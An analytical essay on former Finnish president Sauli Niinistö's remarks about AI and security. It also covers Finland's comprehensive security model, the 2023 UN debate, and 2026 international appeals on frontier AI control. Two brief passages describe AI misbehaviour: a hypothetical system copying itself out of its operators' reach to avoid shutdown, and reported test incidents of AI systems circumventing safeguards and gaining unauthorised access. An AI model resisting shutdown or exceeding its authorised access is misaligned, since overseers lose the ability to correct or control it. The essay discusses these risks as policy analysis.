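# Sauli Niinistö on artificial intelligence as a security threat

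## Niinistö's career and the Finnish view of security

Sauli Niinistö is a Finnish lawyer and centre-right politician who was President of Finland from 1 March 2012 to 1 March 2024. As president, and afterwards as an adviser to the European Commission, he treated new technologies as a security issue. Officials usually count artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and quantum computing among these technologies. He discussed them in Finland, in his 2023 address to the United Nations and in a 2024 report on Europe's preparedness. His background was in law, public finance and foreign policy. The limits of a Finnish president's powers and the way Finland organises itself for crises also help to explain his approach.

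### Career

Niinistö earned his law degree at the University of Turku in 1974 and then practised in and around his home town of Salo, where he sat on the council from 1977 to 1992. He entered Parliament in 1987. His official curriculum vitae, the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland's *President of the Republic of Finland 1.3.2012–1.3.2024*, lists the dates of his later offices. He led the National Coalition Party, Finland's main centre-right party, from 1994 to 2001. He became Minister of Justice and Deputy Prime Minister in April 1995, then moved to the Ministry of Finance in February 1996 and stayed there until April 2003.

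When Niinistö became finance minister, Finland was still suffering from the recession of the early 1990s and unemployment was at a record high. No one has held the post longer, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland's *Biography of Sauli Niinistö*. From 2003 to 2007 he was a vice president of the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, where he was responsible for research and development funding and for the bank's activities in the Nordic countries and Russia. This was probably the closest he came to technology policy before becoming president.

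He lost the 2006 presidential election to Tarja Halonen, returned to Parliament in 2007 and served as its Speaker until 2011. In 2012 he won the presidency in the second round with about 63 per cent of the vote, and in 2018 he was re-elected in the first round with a similar share. Finnish presidents can serve at most two consecutive six-year terms, according to Suomi.fi's *Highest state bodies*, so he could not stand in 2024.

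Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 dominated Niinistö's last two years in office. That May he and Prime Minister Sanna Marin called for Finland to join NATO without delay, and the country became a member on 4 April 2023. His best-documented remarks on technology as president date from the following months, when Finnish foreign policy was largely about Russia and its new NATO membership.

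Niinistö left office on 1 March 2024. That month Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, asked him to write a report on the EU's civilian and military preparedness. The report appeared on 30 October 2024. As Mäki-Reinikka points out in *Building comprehensive security*, it built on the Finnish model of security.

### What a Finnish president can do

The constitution divides executive power between the president and the Government, the cabinet under the prime minister. Power has shifted towards the Government since the constitution of 1919, and EU membership has added to the shift, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland. The president still leads mainly in foreign policy, in cooperation with the Government. The president decides on foreign policy lines and initiatives, sends delegations to international negotiations and signs treaties, though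 Parliament must approve Finland's entry into international obligations. As Supreme Commander of the Defence Forces, the president also sets the basic guidelines of military defence together with the prime minister and the minister of defence, on the recommendation of the forces' commander.

Parliament makes Finland's laws. The Government or members of Parliament propose bills, and the president has three months to sign an act after Parliament passes it. If the president refuses, Parliament can pass the same text again by a simple majority, and it becomes law without the president's confirmation. The president cannot bypass Parliament by decree, because any rule on the rights and duties of individuals requires an act of Parliament. Nor could the president do so through the EU, because the Government prepares Finland's position on EU decisions, so ministers would handle a European law on AI.

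Niinistö therefore had no means of regulating an AI company. His statements about AI and new technology were diplomacy, which could influence what other leaders and the Finnish public worried about but was not binding. His office did give him a part in treaties and military policy, and a head of state who deals with alliances, negotiations and defence will tend to describe a new technology in terms of what states do with it. If such a leader never proposes safety tests for AI models, for example, that is weak evidence that he thinks them unnecessary, because they may just be someone else's job.

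### Comprehensive security

Comprehensive security is the Finnish model in which authorities, companies, organisations and citizens prepare for crises together. The Finnish Government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025), a resolution of 16 January, sets out its current form. Niinistö had left office by then, but the model is much older. The first strategy appeared in 2003, and the 2010 version brought in non-governmental organisations. The 2017 version, which was in force during the second half of his presidency, shifted the model's focus from the state to society as a whole.

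Planning starts from the things that must keep working whatever happens. The strategy calls them vital functions and names seven:

- leadership
- international and EU activities
- defence capability
- internal security
- the economy, infrastructure and security of supply
- the population's capacity to function, with the services that support it
- psychological resilience, meaning people's ability to bear the strain of a crisis and recover from it

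Officials and outside experts then assess which threats could affect these functions, how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do. The assessment leads to a list of duties, of which there are 56, each with a responsible ministry, according to the Security Committee's *Security strategy for society Fact sheet* (2025). For every duty, the ministry and its partners prepare before a crisis through planning, training, equipment, staff and joint exercises. When a threat materialises, they use these preparations to limit the damage and help society recover. A yearly report to the country's leaders describes how the whole system is doing.

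A breakdown in food supply, for example, is one of the threats in the strategy, and securing the supply of food and daily goods is one of the 56 duties. The state stocks grain to prepare for this. In April 2026, when a war in the Middle East was disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain* (2026) put the state's stock of food grain at nine months of normal consumption. Compulsory and emergency stocks of fuel would last at least five months. But the agency also found gaps, including in the supply of fertiliser, the back-up systems of waterworks and the reliability of grocery shops in a disruption.

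The National Emergency Supply Agency has no warehouses of its own. According to its *Methods and tools*, the agency agrees on quantities with companies, which circulate the goods through their ordinary business. This also keeps old grain from piling up. Besides the state's stocks, there are compulsory stocks, which the law requires certain companies to hold, and stocks based on contracts between companies and the agency.

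Much of the Finnish model prepares for disruptions regardless of their cause. A grain reserve, for example, is useful whether a shortage results from a blockade, a crop failure or a cyberattack on the ports. The strategy illustrates the threat environment with fifteen entries, from disruptions in water supply to the use of military force. None is a technology, although the text names technological developments as a source of threats, alongside human action and natural causes. A Finnish planner is therefore more likely to encounter AI as one possible cause of a power cut or a disinformation campaign than as a subject of its own.

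The model also depends on people in different sectors knowing one another before anything goes wrong. Since 1961 Finland has run National Defence Courses, which bring civilian and military leaders together to study foreign, security and defence policy. Participation is by invitation only, and almost everyone invited accepts, according to Monocle's *Defence / Finland*, which put the number of past participants at almost 10,000. The course takes nearly four weeks of participants' working time, and Wikström, in *Defence courses keep up with the times*, mentions refresher courses five and ten years later.

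Finland developed this security model largely because of Russia. It shares a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia and fought the Soviet Union in the Winter War of 1939–40 and the Continuation War of 1941–44. ISIG, an Italian research institute, counts the wars and the border among the conditions that formed the model, along with a harsh climate, a thinly spread population and high trust in the authorities. The model grew out of total defence, the older idea of using all of society's resources to defend the country. As a small country beside a far larger neighbour, and outside any military alliance until 2023, Finland had to plan on using everything it had. It retains parts of that approach, including conscription and the Defence Forces' reliance on the civilian health system for medical care.

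Finland's security policy also covers pandemics and storms, but it was first designed to deal with a hostile state. Niinistö spent twelve years as Supreme Commander under that policy, so he could be expected to ask first what an adversary might do with AI.

### The Kultaranta Talks

Niinistö started the Kultaranta Talks, a yearly discussion of foreign and security policy that Finland's president hosts, normally at Kultaranta, the presidential summer residence in Naantali. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs, a research institute in Helsinki, co-organised the first talks, held on 16–17 June 2013 with some 100 invited experts, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland's *Finland's foreign and security policy to be discussed at Kultaranta in summer* (2013). Niinistö's successor, Alexander Stubb, has continued them. About 160 people were on the guest list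 in June 2026, according to the Office's *The Kultaranta Talks 2026 provided perspectives on a world in transition* (2026).

The guests are politicians, researchers, civil servants, business people, representatives of civil society organisations and journalists, much the same groups that comprehensive security tries to bring together. Panel discussions take up most of the time. In 2023 the president gave the opening address and closing remarks, and one panel covered global technology competition and security, according to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Kultaranta Talks 2023 begin on Sunday* (2023). That year the participants met at the Presidential Palace in Helsinki because Kultaranta was under renovation.

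Participants in the Kultaranta Talks make no decisions, but the Finnish Broadcasting Company shows the event live, so a president who speaks there addresses the country as well as the hundred or so people in the room. A remark at Kultaranta is a public statement of what the president thinks deserves attention, though an answer in a discussion carries less weight than a prepared speech.

### Three dangers that "the AI threat" can mean

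When a politician calls AI a threat, the word can refer to at least three different dangers, and they call for different remedies.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system that runs a company's servers might copy itself to machines its operators cannot reach when they try to shut it down. Much of the remedy lies with developers, who can research how to make AI reliably do what its operators intend, test systems before release and monitor them closely afterwards. If those measures prove too weak, governments can limit the development of the most capable systems. They would need agreements with their rivals to make the limits hold, since a system that escapes in one country can do harm in another.

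Misuse is harm done by people who use a working AI system as a weapon or tool. A foreign intelligence service might, for instance, use AI to forge thousands of videos of the candidates in the week before an election. The system does what its user wants, so the remedies are aimed at the user. They include restrictions on access to dangerous capabilities, police work, cyber defence and international rules on weapons. Preparedness also helps, and the Finnish strategy already treats critical media literacy as a way for citizens to recognise attempts to manipulate them. Preparedness helps less against loss of control, because response and recovery assume that somebody can still end the crisis.

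Falling behind a rival state is nearly the opposite danger, because the problem is having too little AI. A country's air defences might fail because an opponent's AI-guided drones adapt faster than the country's engineers can. The usual remedies are to invest in research, chips and data centres, cooperate more closely with allies, and slow the rival with export controls. This is the danger most closely tied to great power competition, the rivalry between the strongest states, today mainly the United States and China.

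A government that fears falling behind in AI will want development to go faster, while one that fears losing control of AI may want it to slow down. A politician can have both fears, but a call for more investment is not evidence that they fear losing control.

Calls for international rules are harder to classify, because a treaty might address misuse by banning a type of weapon, or loss of control by restricting systems that nobody can reliably stop. The word "control" is also ambiguous, because people often describe a technology as out of control when they mean that no law governs it. A speaker has warned of loss of control only if, in their account, the AI system itself acts against the people in charge of it.

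## The Kultaranta Talks of 2023 and his other remarks in Finland

Niinistö hosted the Kultaranta Talks for the last time on 18 and 19 June 2023. The theme was how Finland should respond to a more competitive and divided world. He mentioned AI once, in his opening speech. In several other speeches between 2018 and 2024, he spoke only of "new" or "disruptive" technologies, or did not mention technology at all.

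### The opening speech

Most of the speech dealt with Russia's war in Ukraine, the West's declining appeal elsewhere in the world and Finland's new NATO membership. Technology took up seven sentences in the middle, right after a passage on China and the United States. Niinistö (2023) said in *President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö’s opening speech* that great power competition was heating up in technology too. He said Finland's competitiveness and national security were becoming "more and more tightly entangled" with revolutionary technologies, and gave AI and biotechnology as examples. He added that technological development was speeding up and that the world seemed to be dividing into blocs in this field as in others.

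He did not explain why technological blocs would hurt Finland, but he had discussed the problem at more length two years earlier. In *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö* (Niinistö, 2021), he told the country's ambassadors that technology was both a platform for great power competition and one of its main motives. The great powers were racing to make their own technologies and standards the leading ones. He said this put Finland in a difficult position because it relies on an open economy and cooperation. Europe had the same problem and would lose more influence if it could not keep up.

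The danger here is falling behind, or getting stuck between two sides that are both ahead. His point about pace is harder to classify, because people who fear losing control of AI also often mention its speed, since safety tests and laws may come too late. But Niinistö did not say where the acceleration would lead, and he then asked for closer cooperation with technology companies. This suggests he was worried about Finland being too slow.

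Niinistö also did not suggest that AI could cause a catastrophe, though just before the technology passage he had said that a crisis between China and the United States would be "disastrous to the whole world".

### The visit to the US West Coast

Niinistö told the Kultaranta guests that on a trip to the US West Coast in March 2023 he had seen how Americans were "boosting cooperation between technology companies and the public sector". As a remedy, he proposed that Finland do more of this too, saying that companies and the state shared the aim of improving security. He did not say what the cooperation should consist of.

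No Finnish head of state had visited the West Coast for decades, according to the Office of the President of Finland (2023). On 6 March Niinistö went to the headquarters of Microsoft and Amazon and addressed the legislature of Washington State. The next day he joined a panel at Stanford University on security policy, superpower competition and new technologies. He said that companies and the state had converging security interests and had to work together as technology competition accelerated.

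A business delegation travelled with him. When he explained why it was important, he treated technology mainly as a source of answers, saying that today's main challenges, including safety and climate change, were "very technology-intensive, at least if we think in terms of solutions".

Another panellist, Alex Stamos, who directed the Stanford Internet Observatory, argued more fully for cooperation, according to The Stanford Daily's *President Niinistö of Finland visits Stanford, calls for trans-atlantic security cooperation* (2023). He said that Ukrainian companies saw themselves as part of their country's defence, while Western companies had not really understood that they were political players. He expected the United States to suffer in a war with Russia or China, partly for this reason, and thought Finland could help NATO with its experience of public-private cooperation. Risto Siilasmaa,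 who chaired the Finnish government's Technology Advisory Board, called for smart regulation and said politicians would have to go back to school to produce it. The newspaper reported Niinistö's call for public-private cooperation but no remarks about AI by him or anyone else.

Cooperation of this kind makes sense for defending against cyberattacks and keeping up with rivals, since companies have much of the expertise and run many of the networks. Finland already does something similar with grain and fuel, where the state relies on companies to hold emergency stocks. Cooperation is less useful for preventing loss of control, because a government might have to stop a company from releasing a model, which is harder if the government also depends on that company for its defence.

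On 9 March the Finnish embassy in Washington held an event on partnerships in defence and emerging technologies. Niinistö, Nokia's chief executive and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee were among the keynote speakers, according to Finland Abroad's *President Niinistö historically visited both the West and East Coasts* (2023). The Finnish news service MTV Uutiset published a running account of his press conference in the city. He described the trip's topics as weighted towards technology and the economy, but his answers in that account were about NATO and the explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines.

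### Reactions and the closing day

Prime Minister Sanna Marin, the first to comment on the opening speech at Kultaranta, said there was concern about Finland's technological capabilities and competence, according to the Office of the President of Finland's *Kultaranta Talks 2023 started with focus on the geopolitical situation, superpower competition* (2023). The COVID-19 pandemic had exposed dependencies on others, and she asked whether Finland was sufficiently prepared in this field. Like Niinistö, she worried about having too little technology.

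Other guests then raised different subjects. An economist from the Bank of Finland asked how the West could win over countries that had not taken sides on the war, and the finance minister talked about Nordic cooperation. The Office left the technology passage out of its summary of the speech, so the president's staff probably did not consider it a main point.

Other speakers gave AI more attention the next day. The last panel, on global technology competition and security, consisted of Mikko Hyppönen of the cybersecurity company WithSecure, Tuuli Koivu of the bank Nordea, Saana Nilsson of the Finnish Security and Intelligence Service and Valtteri Vuorisalo of the University of Tampere. According to the Office of the President of Finland, they especially stressed the rapid development of AI, which they saw as shaping societies and international politics, and also emphasised China's unpredictability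 in technology competition. They praised Finnish expertise in quantum computing but wanted more investment in research and development to keep the country near the front. The Office did not record which panellist said what, and its account includes no warning that AI systems might act against the people in charge of them.

In his closing remarks after the panel, Niinistö said that the guests had often mentioned Xi, Putin and Trump that day, and that it always amazed him how much the world entrusts to "such an incredibly small group of people".

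All three people he named are politicians. He added that "some other hands" were involved but did not say whose. That is too little to show that he was talking about technology or the few executives who run the leading AI companies, even though the remark followed a discussion of AI. His other reported remarks were about why it is important to understand how other people think, and about NATO membership, which he said had made Finland safer but no bigger.

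### Opportunities, threats and partners

Niinistö's clearest statement on how to handle a new technology was about quantum computers. On 10 October 2023 the research centre VTT and the company IQM launched a quantum computer in Espoo with 20 qubits, the basic units of information in such machines. Niinistö (2023), in *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, told the guests that quantum technology would have uses ranging from vaccine development to defence. He said that Finland and its partners had to make full use of the opportunities it would bring and manage the threats effectively.

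He did not name any of the threats, although a familiar one is that a large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. He gave more detail on the opportunities, saying that Finland was one of the few countries that could build a quantum computer entirely with domestic expertise. It had LUMI, which he called Europe's most powerful supercomputer, and was aiming for a 300-qubit machine. He also returned to great power competition, saying that the race for superiority was mostly between the United States and China but affected everyone, and that Finland had to rely on its strengths.

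Managing threats, like preparedness, only works while people can still step in. It is safe to assume they can with a quantum computer, which only carries out the calculations its users give it, but not necessarily with advanced AI. Niinistö did not mention AI at the launch, so the speech does not show whether he thought the same approach would work for it.

Niinistö had come closer to a general warning in 2021, when he told the ambassadors that new technologies made all kinds of good things possible, but that problems and threats were also starting to emerge as they transformed economies and societies. He said no one could tackle these alone and called for "wide-ranging global co-operation", which he said great power competition was hindering.

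Earlier in the same speech, he had listed new technologies alongside war and peace, climate change, biodiversity loss and pandemics as issues that rival blocs could only address together. He suggested that heads of state from different continents might hold a summit on these shared responsibilities, in the spirit of the 1975 Helsinki conference, where Cold War opponents had agreed on principles for European security. He had already discussed the idea with colleagues in Washington, Berlin, Moscow and Beijing.

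By 2023 Niinistö was talking about cooperation among a smaller group of countries, at least in Finland. At the quantum launch he called working with "like-minded partners" crucial, and at Kultaranta he gave an American example. The most likely reason is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which ended most hopes of a summit that included Moscow. The audience may have mattered too, because in Finland he was speaking mainly to Finns and their partners, while his UN address that September was for all governments.

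### How much weight AI had

Two months after the Kultaranta Talks, Niinistö gave his yearly foreign policy speech to the heads of Finland's diplomatic missions. *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö* (Niinistö, 2023) does not mention AI. The closest remark, in a passage mainly about Russia, was that cyber and hybrid operations had become commonplace. Hybrid operations combine methods such as disinformation and sabotage, usually short of open war.

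He spent much longer on climate change. He said the world was possibly about to cross "irreversible tipping points" and that the summer's heat and floods were a foretaste of what would come if people could not bring climate change under control. Niinistö was evidently willing to warn in public about a process that might escape human control, though in this speech that process was climate change.

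Niinistö ranked his concerns most plainly on 1 January 2024, in *New Year’s Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö* (Niinistö, 2024). He told Finns that climate change and global division, particularly between China and the United States, were the two fateful questions dominating the global future. He mentioned "disruptive technologies" much later, in a list of factors that were changing the world into something totally different. He then turned to schools, saying that Finland's national capital was competence and that young people would not manage in life without reading, mathematics and good physical condition, however modern teaching became.

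On 1 March 2024, his last day in office, Niinistö mentioned technology in one sentence of his *Address to the Diplomatic Corps by President Sauli Niinistö* (Niinistö, 2024). He said emerging technologies were advancing "at a breath-taking speed", after a sentence on geopolitical upheaval and before one on climate and biodiversity. At his final press conference the day before, he talked about Russia, Ukraine and NATO, according to ERR News' *Sauli Niinistö references Russia, Ukraine and NATO in final press conference*. He also said that nuclear weapons would destroy Finland if anyone used them.

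Counting only the times Niinistö said "artificial intelligence" would understate his interest in it, because broader terms such as "disruptive technologies" normally include AI. But even if every passage with such terms counts as a remark on AI, most are short, and in them he often says only that change is fast.

The war in Ukraine explains only part of this. Well before the full-scale invasion, Niinistö (2018), in *Opening remarks of the President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, opened that year's Kultaranta Talks by discussing the decline of the rules-based international order and did not mention technology. A year later, Niinistö (2019), in *Speech by President of the Republic Sauli Niinistö at the Ambassadors’ Conference*, described a triangle of Washington, Beijing and Moscow that put pressure on Europe, again without mentioning technology. He seems to have made technology,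 including AI, a more regular theme from about 2021, but it ranked well below great power relations and climate change.

### Loss of control

Niinistö did not warn that AI could escape human control in any of the texts checked. These were:

- his Kultaranta opening speeches of 2018 and 2023
- his speeches to Finland's ambassadors in 2019, 2021 and 2023
- the quantum launch speech, the 2024 New Year's speech and his farewell to foreign diplomats
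- written reports of his 2023 visit to the United States, the 2018 and 2023 Kultaranta Talks and his last press conference
- two texts from the Boston Global Forum, an American organisation that works on AI ethics and cybersecurity

The check did not cover his interviews with the Finnish Broadcasting Company, Swedish-language media, video recordings or the text of his Washington keynote, any of which may include remarks on AI.

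The Boston Global Forum gave Niinistö an award in December 2018, at an event on using AI against disinformation. In his video message, published in the Forum's *World Leader for Peace and Security Award 2018* (2018), he said that digital societies were more vulnerable to "accidental incidents as well as to malicious behavior by others". He did not mention AI, and "accidental incidents" could mean ordinary software faults. He recommended public awareness, resilience in all sectors of society, and stronger international cooperation and rules. When he met the Forum's chief executive in Helsinki in June 2025, they talked about innovation and education, according to the Forum's *Finland with Every Citizen an Innovator* (2025).

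António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, raised the issue of human control when he closed the Kultaranta Talks on 18 June 2018, while Niinistö was host. According to the Office of the President of Finland, he said that it would be hard to create laws to keep AI and genetic technologies under control, and cited autonomous weapons beyond any human control as a particular threat. Such weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. An army that chose to use them would be misusing them, but it might also find that it could not call them back. Guterres wanted the UN to be a platform where governments, companies and others could work on such problems, and said that Microsoft and Google had shown interest.

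Niinistö thanked Guterres for his "very wise thoughts" and agreed that people were living in a better world than ever. His reported reply does not mention weapons or AI, and a host's thanks are poor evidence that he shared a particular fear. Alexander Stubb, a later Finnish president, called for the most advanced AI models to stay under human control in a joint appeal with Norway's prime minister. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) announced the appeal on 21 September 2026.

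## The 2023 UN address and what other leaders said about AI

On 20 September 2023 Niinistö spoke for the last time as president at the UN General Assembly's annual general debate. Many national leaders talked about AI that year. Niinistö talked mainly about the UN, Ukraine and climate change, and mentioned technology twice without naming AI. Three years later his successor appealed at the same gathering for the most capable AI models to be kept under human control.

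### The arms control passage

The longer of the two remarks is part of a passage on arms control. Niinistö (2023), in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, said that the international system of arms control was eroding, that states had abandoned important treaties and that what remained seemed to be in jeopardy. He said that rebuilding it would be difficult, but that a world without "mutually agreed-upon rules and transparency" was unpredictable. He added, in three short sentences, that emerging technologies were complicating the picture further, that the risks were mounting and that states had to come together to tackle these issues. He then turned to armed conflicts and humanitarian aid.

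He did not say which treaties he meant. The day before, US President Joe Biden had accused Russia of suspending New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and of leaving the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

AI is a good example of how new technologies complicate arms control, though Niinistö did not explain the problem himself. A treaty on missiles can work because inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph their silos. Whether a drone picks its own targets depends on its software, which nobody can see from outside and which an army can change after inspectors leave. Compliance with rules on such weapons is therefore harder to verify, and states are less willing to accept limits if they cannot tell whether their rivals are keeping to them.

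The passage does not name AI, and Niinistö proposed no treaty, body or rule for AI or any other technology.

### Was it a call for rules on AI?

There is a reasonable case that it was. "Emerging technologies" usually includes AI, and Biden (2023), in *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, had used the same term a day earlier with AI as his only example. At Kultaranta in June, Niinistö had named AI as one of the revolutionary technologies he had in mind. In New York, his sentence on technology came right after one on the need for agreed rules and just before he asked states to act together. He also praised the New Agenda for Peace, a set of proposals by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. When Guterres presented these proposals to the Assembly, he then asked for new governance frameworks for threats "from artificial intelligence to lethal autonomous weapons".

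The rules Niinistö was talking about were arms control treaties, which states already had and were giving up. He mentioned technology as something that made the problem worse, and his sentence could apply just as well to hypersonic missiles or cyber weapons as to AI. He asked only that states come together on technology, but he was more specific about other subjects. He wanted new commitments to cut emissions and a limit of 1.5 degrees on warming, and he wanted the peace discussions on Ukraine recently held in Jeddah to continue.

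His other remark on technology was about its benefits. He listed climate change, pandemics, poverty and wars as challenges that no country or group of like-minded countries could solve alone, and added that the opportunities of new technologies were also "best harnessed together". His staff seem to have thought this remark the more important. The summary in the President of the Republic of Finland's *President Niinistö at the UN General Assembly in New York* (2023) repeats the lines on opportunities and arms control but leaves out the one on emerging technologies, so it doesn't show that he linked technology to any risk.

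Niinistö's speech does not seem to warn about losing control of AI. At most, he was asking states to discuss the military risks of new technologies, probably including AI, which is a concern about misuse. He used the word "existential" to describe climate change and biodiversity loss, not AI.

In 2021, Niinistö had already told Finland's ambassadors much the same thing about the need for worldwide cooperation on technology. But in the 2023 UN address, when he recalled his first speech to the Assembly from more than ten years earlier, he talked about what he had said on economic growth in the Global South and did not mention technology.

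### What other leaders said that week

Guterres, Biden and Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, all mentioned AI in their speeches. In *Secretary-General's address to the General Assembly*, which opened the debate on 19 September, Guterres (2023) counted disruptive technologies and the climate crisis among the world's existential threats. He recalled that only two other leaders had mentioned AI when he raised it in 2017, and said everyone was now talking about it. Biden spoke the same day and gave AI a few sentences in a long speech. Dowden spoke three days later and devoted most of his speech to AI.

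Only Dowden clearly warned about loss of control. In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, Dowden (2023) said that the main risks of frontier AI, the most capable general models, would come from misuse, misadventure or misalignment. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims other than those people intended. He said that many people argued that even the creators of these systems could not explain or predict the systems' behaviour. He listed "losing control of the machines themselves" as one of the most serious dangers, along with cyberattacks and threats to biosecurity. He responded to those who thought this was science fiction by quoting the statement by hundreds of AI developers and researchers that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

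Guterres came close to such a warning. In the English version that the Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA78* (2023) quotes, he said that generative AI might lead people "across a Rubicon and into more danger than we can control". This could mean that people would lose control of AI systems, or that laws would be too weak to deal with how people used them. The rest of the passage suggests the second, because it is about human rights and the dangers he described were online surveillance, hate speech and disinformation. He also mentioned weapons that function without human control, as he had at Kultaranta in 2018.

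Biden's remark is similarly ambiguous. He wanted to make sure that people governed AI and not the reverse, but he did not say how AI might come to govern people. Just before this, he had raised the issue of misuse, saying that countries should not use emerging technologies as "weapons of oppression".

Guterres and Dowden both offered a mechanism. Guterres said he would appoint an advisory body on AI that month, which would make recommendations by the end of the year. He also noted that some people wanted a new global organisation for AI, and mentioned three possible models:

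- the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons
- the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel
- the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and has no power over anyone

These would lead to very different organisations, and Guterres left the choice to member states.

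Dowden invited governments to Britain's AI Safety Summit that November and said such meetings should happen more than once a year. He also presented the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British body that was learning to test models from outside by trying to make them misbehave. Companies, he said, "must not mark their own homework". Although he worried about loss of control, he rejected the idea of slowing down and did not believe that anyone could hold back the development of AI.

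Biden promised to work through the UN and other international bodies, and directly with other leaders, including those of America's competitors, but proposed nothing new. He said the United States was strengthening rules so that AI would be safe before companies released it.

Niinistö knew what Guterres had said, since he quoted the speech's line that the UN was created for "moments of maximum danger and minimum agreement". He also met Guterres during the week. He had less to offer on AI than the other three, since Finland was not organising a summit or home to the leading AI companies. But leaders of other small countries mentioned AI in the debate. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, supported Guterres's advisory body, according to the Digital Watch Observatory. The foreign ministers of Sweden and Iceland also mentioned risks from AI, so Nordic leaders did not generally avoid the subject.

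The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, said common rules were needed on the use of generative AI as a weapon. A generous reader might take Niinistö to have meant roughly the same thing, but Scholz said it outright.

### The appeal of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, Niinistö's successor, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched the appeal mentioned in the previous section. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). By then 22 leaders had signed it. They were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Both Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo signed for Finland. No leader had signed for the United States or China, where most of the leading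 AI developers are based.

The signatories gave two main reasons for acting now. The first was that AI systems had recently got around the safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to real systems without authorisation. These were small-scale losses of control, because the systems did things that the people running them had tried to prevent. The second was that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The signatories concluded that AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control".

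They made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
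- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that governments or companies define in advance, such as being able to carry out a major cyberattack without human help. An institution that helps with verification would resemble the atomic energy agency more than Guterres's other two models from 2023. The appeal asks UN members only to "explore" creating this institution. As described, the institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model but could not stop it. The appeal also calls for mandatory testing, but it addresses that request to companies, and only governments can make testing compulsory. It includes no deadline, penalty or pause in development.

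Stubb and Støre went somewhat further in the announcement by the Office of the President of Finland. Stubb said that humans should be in control and that countries could respond to AI by competing, cooperating or withdrawing, with cooperation being the right choice. Støre said that development of the most advanced models had to proceed at a pace that let people keep control of it. This implies that AI development may have to slow down, which Niinistö had not suggested when he talked about the speed of technological change.

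Stubb had the same constitutional powers as Niinistö and asked for safety tests and an international institution, although he could not create either. The limits of the office therefore do not fully explain why Niinistö did not ask for them. Timing is a better explanation, at least in part. By 2026 the signatories could point to incidents that had already happened, while in 2023 loss of control was mostly a prediction. Dowden took that prediction seriously, but few heads of state or government had made it a priority.

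Neither the appeal nor the announcement mentions Niinistö or indicates that he influenced the appeal. The signatories were serving leaders and ministers, and he had been out of office for more than two years, so the lack of his signature does not show what he thought of it.

### Responses and the Paris declaration

Guterres welcomed the appeal, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The day after the launch, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that 21 countries and the European Commission supported the appeal. AI was a much bigger subject at the UN than in Niinistö's time. During that year's high-level week, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The Security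 Council also met to discuss AI on 23 September.

On 9 November, seven weeks after the appeal, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that ended with a declaration on AI safety. Stubb took part by video (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) names the appeal as part of the groundwork and describes "loss of control" as a risk that arises when models become more autonomous or misaligned.

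Unlike the appeal, the declaration was also signed by companies. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Finland, Norway, Canada, the Netherlands and Bahrain had backed the appeal at its launch, while France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six states and ten companies, but the government's list is probably more reliable. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

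The developers made one promise directly related to loss of control, which was to have mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. This matters because a model could cause harm before its release. But the promise covers only operations "within their control". Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people can run copies that the company cannot switch off. The signatories acknowledged that users can also remove the safeguards from such models, but did not agree on a solution.

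The declaration is often weaker than what the appeal requested. The appeal called for mandatory testing and independent evaluation. In Paris the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. The signatories recognised the value of better incident reporting and agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They did commit to publishing the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make models easier to compare. The declaration does not propose a new international institution.

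According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc also pointed out that it set no shared limits on risk. This criticism seems right, because the signatories did not agree on what test result would be bad enough to stop a release. A company can test a model thoroughly, publish the results and still release it. Even so, the declaration got several leading developers to accept in writing that loss of control is a risk they have to manage.

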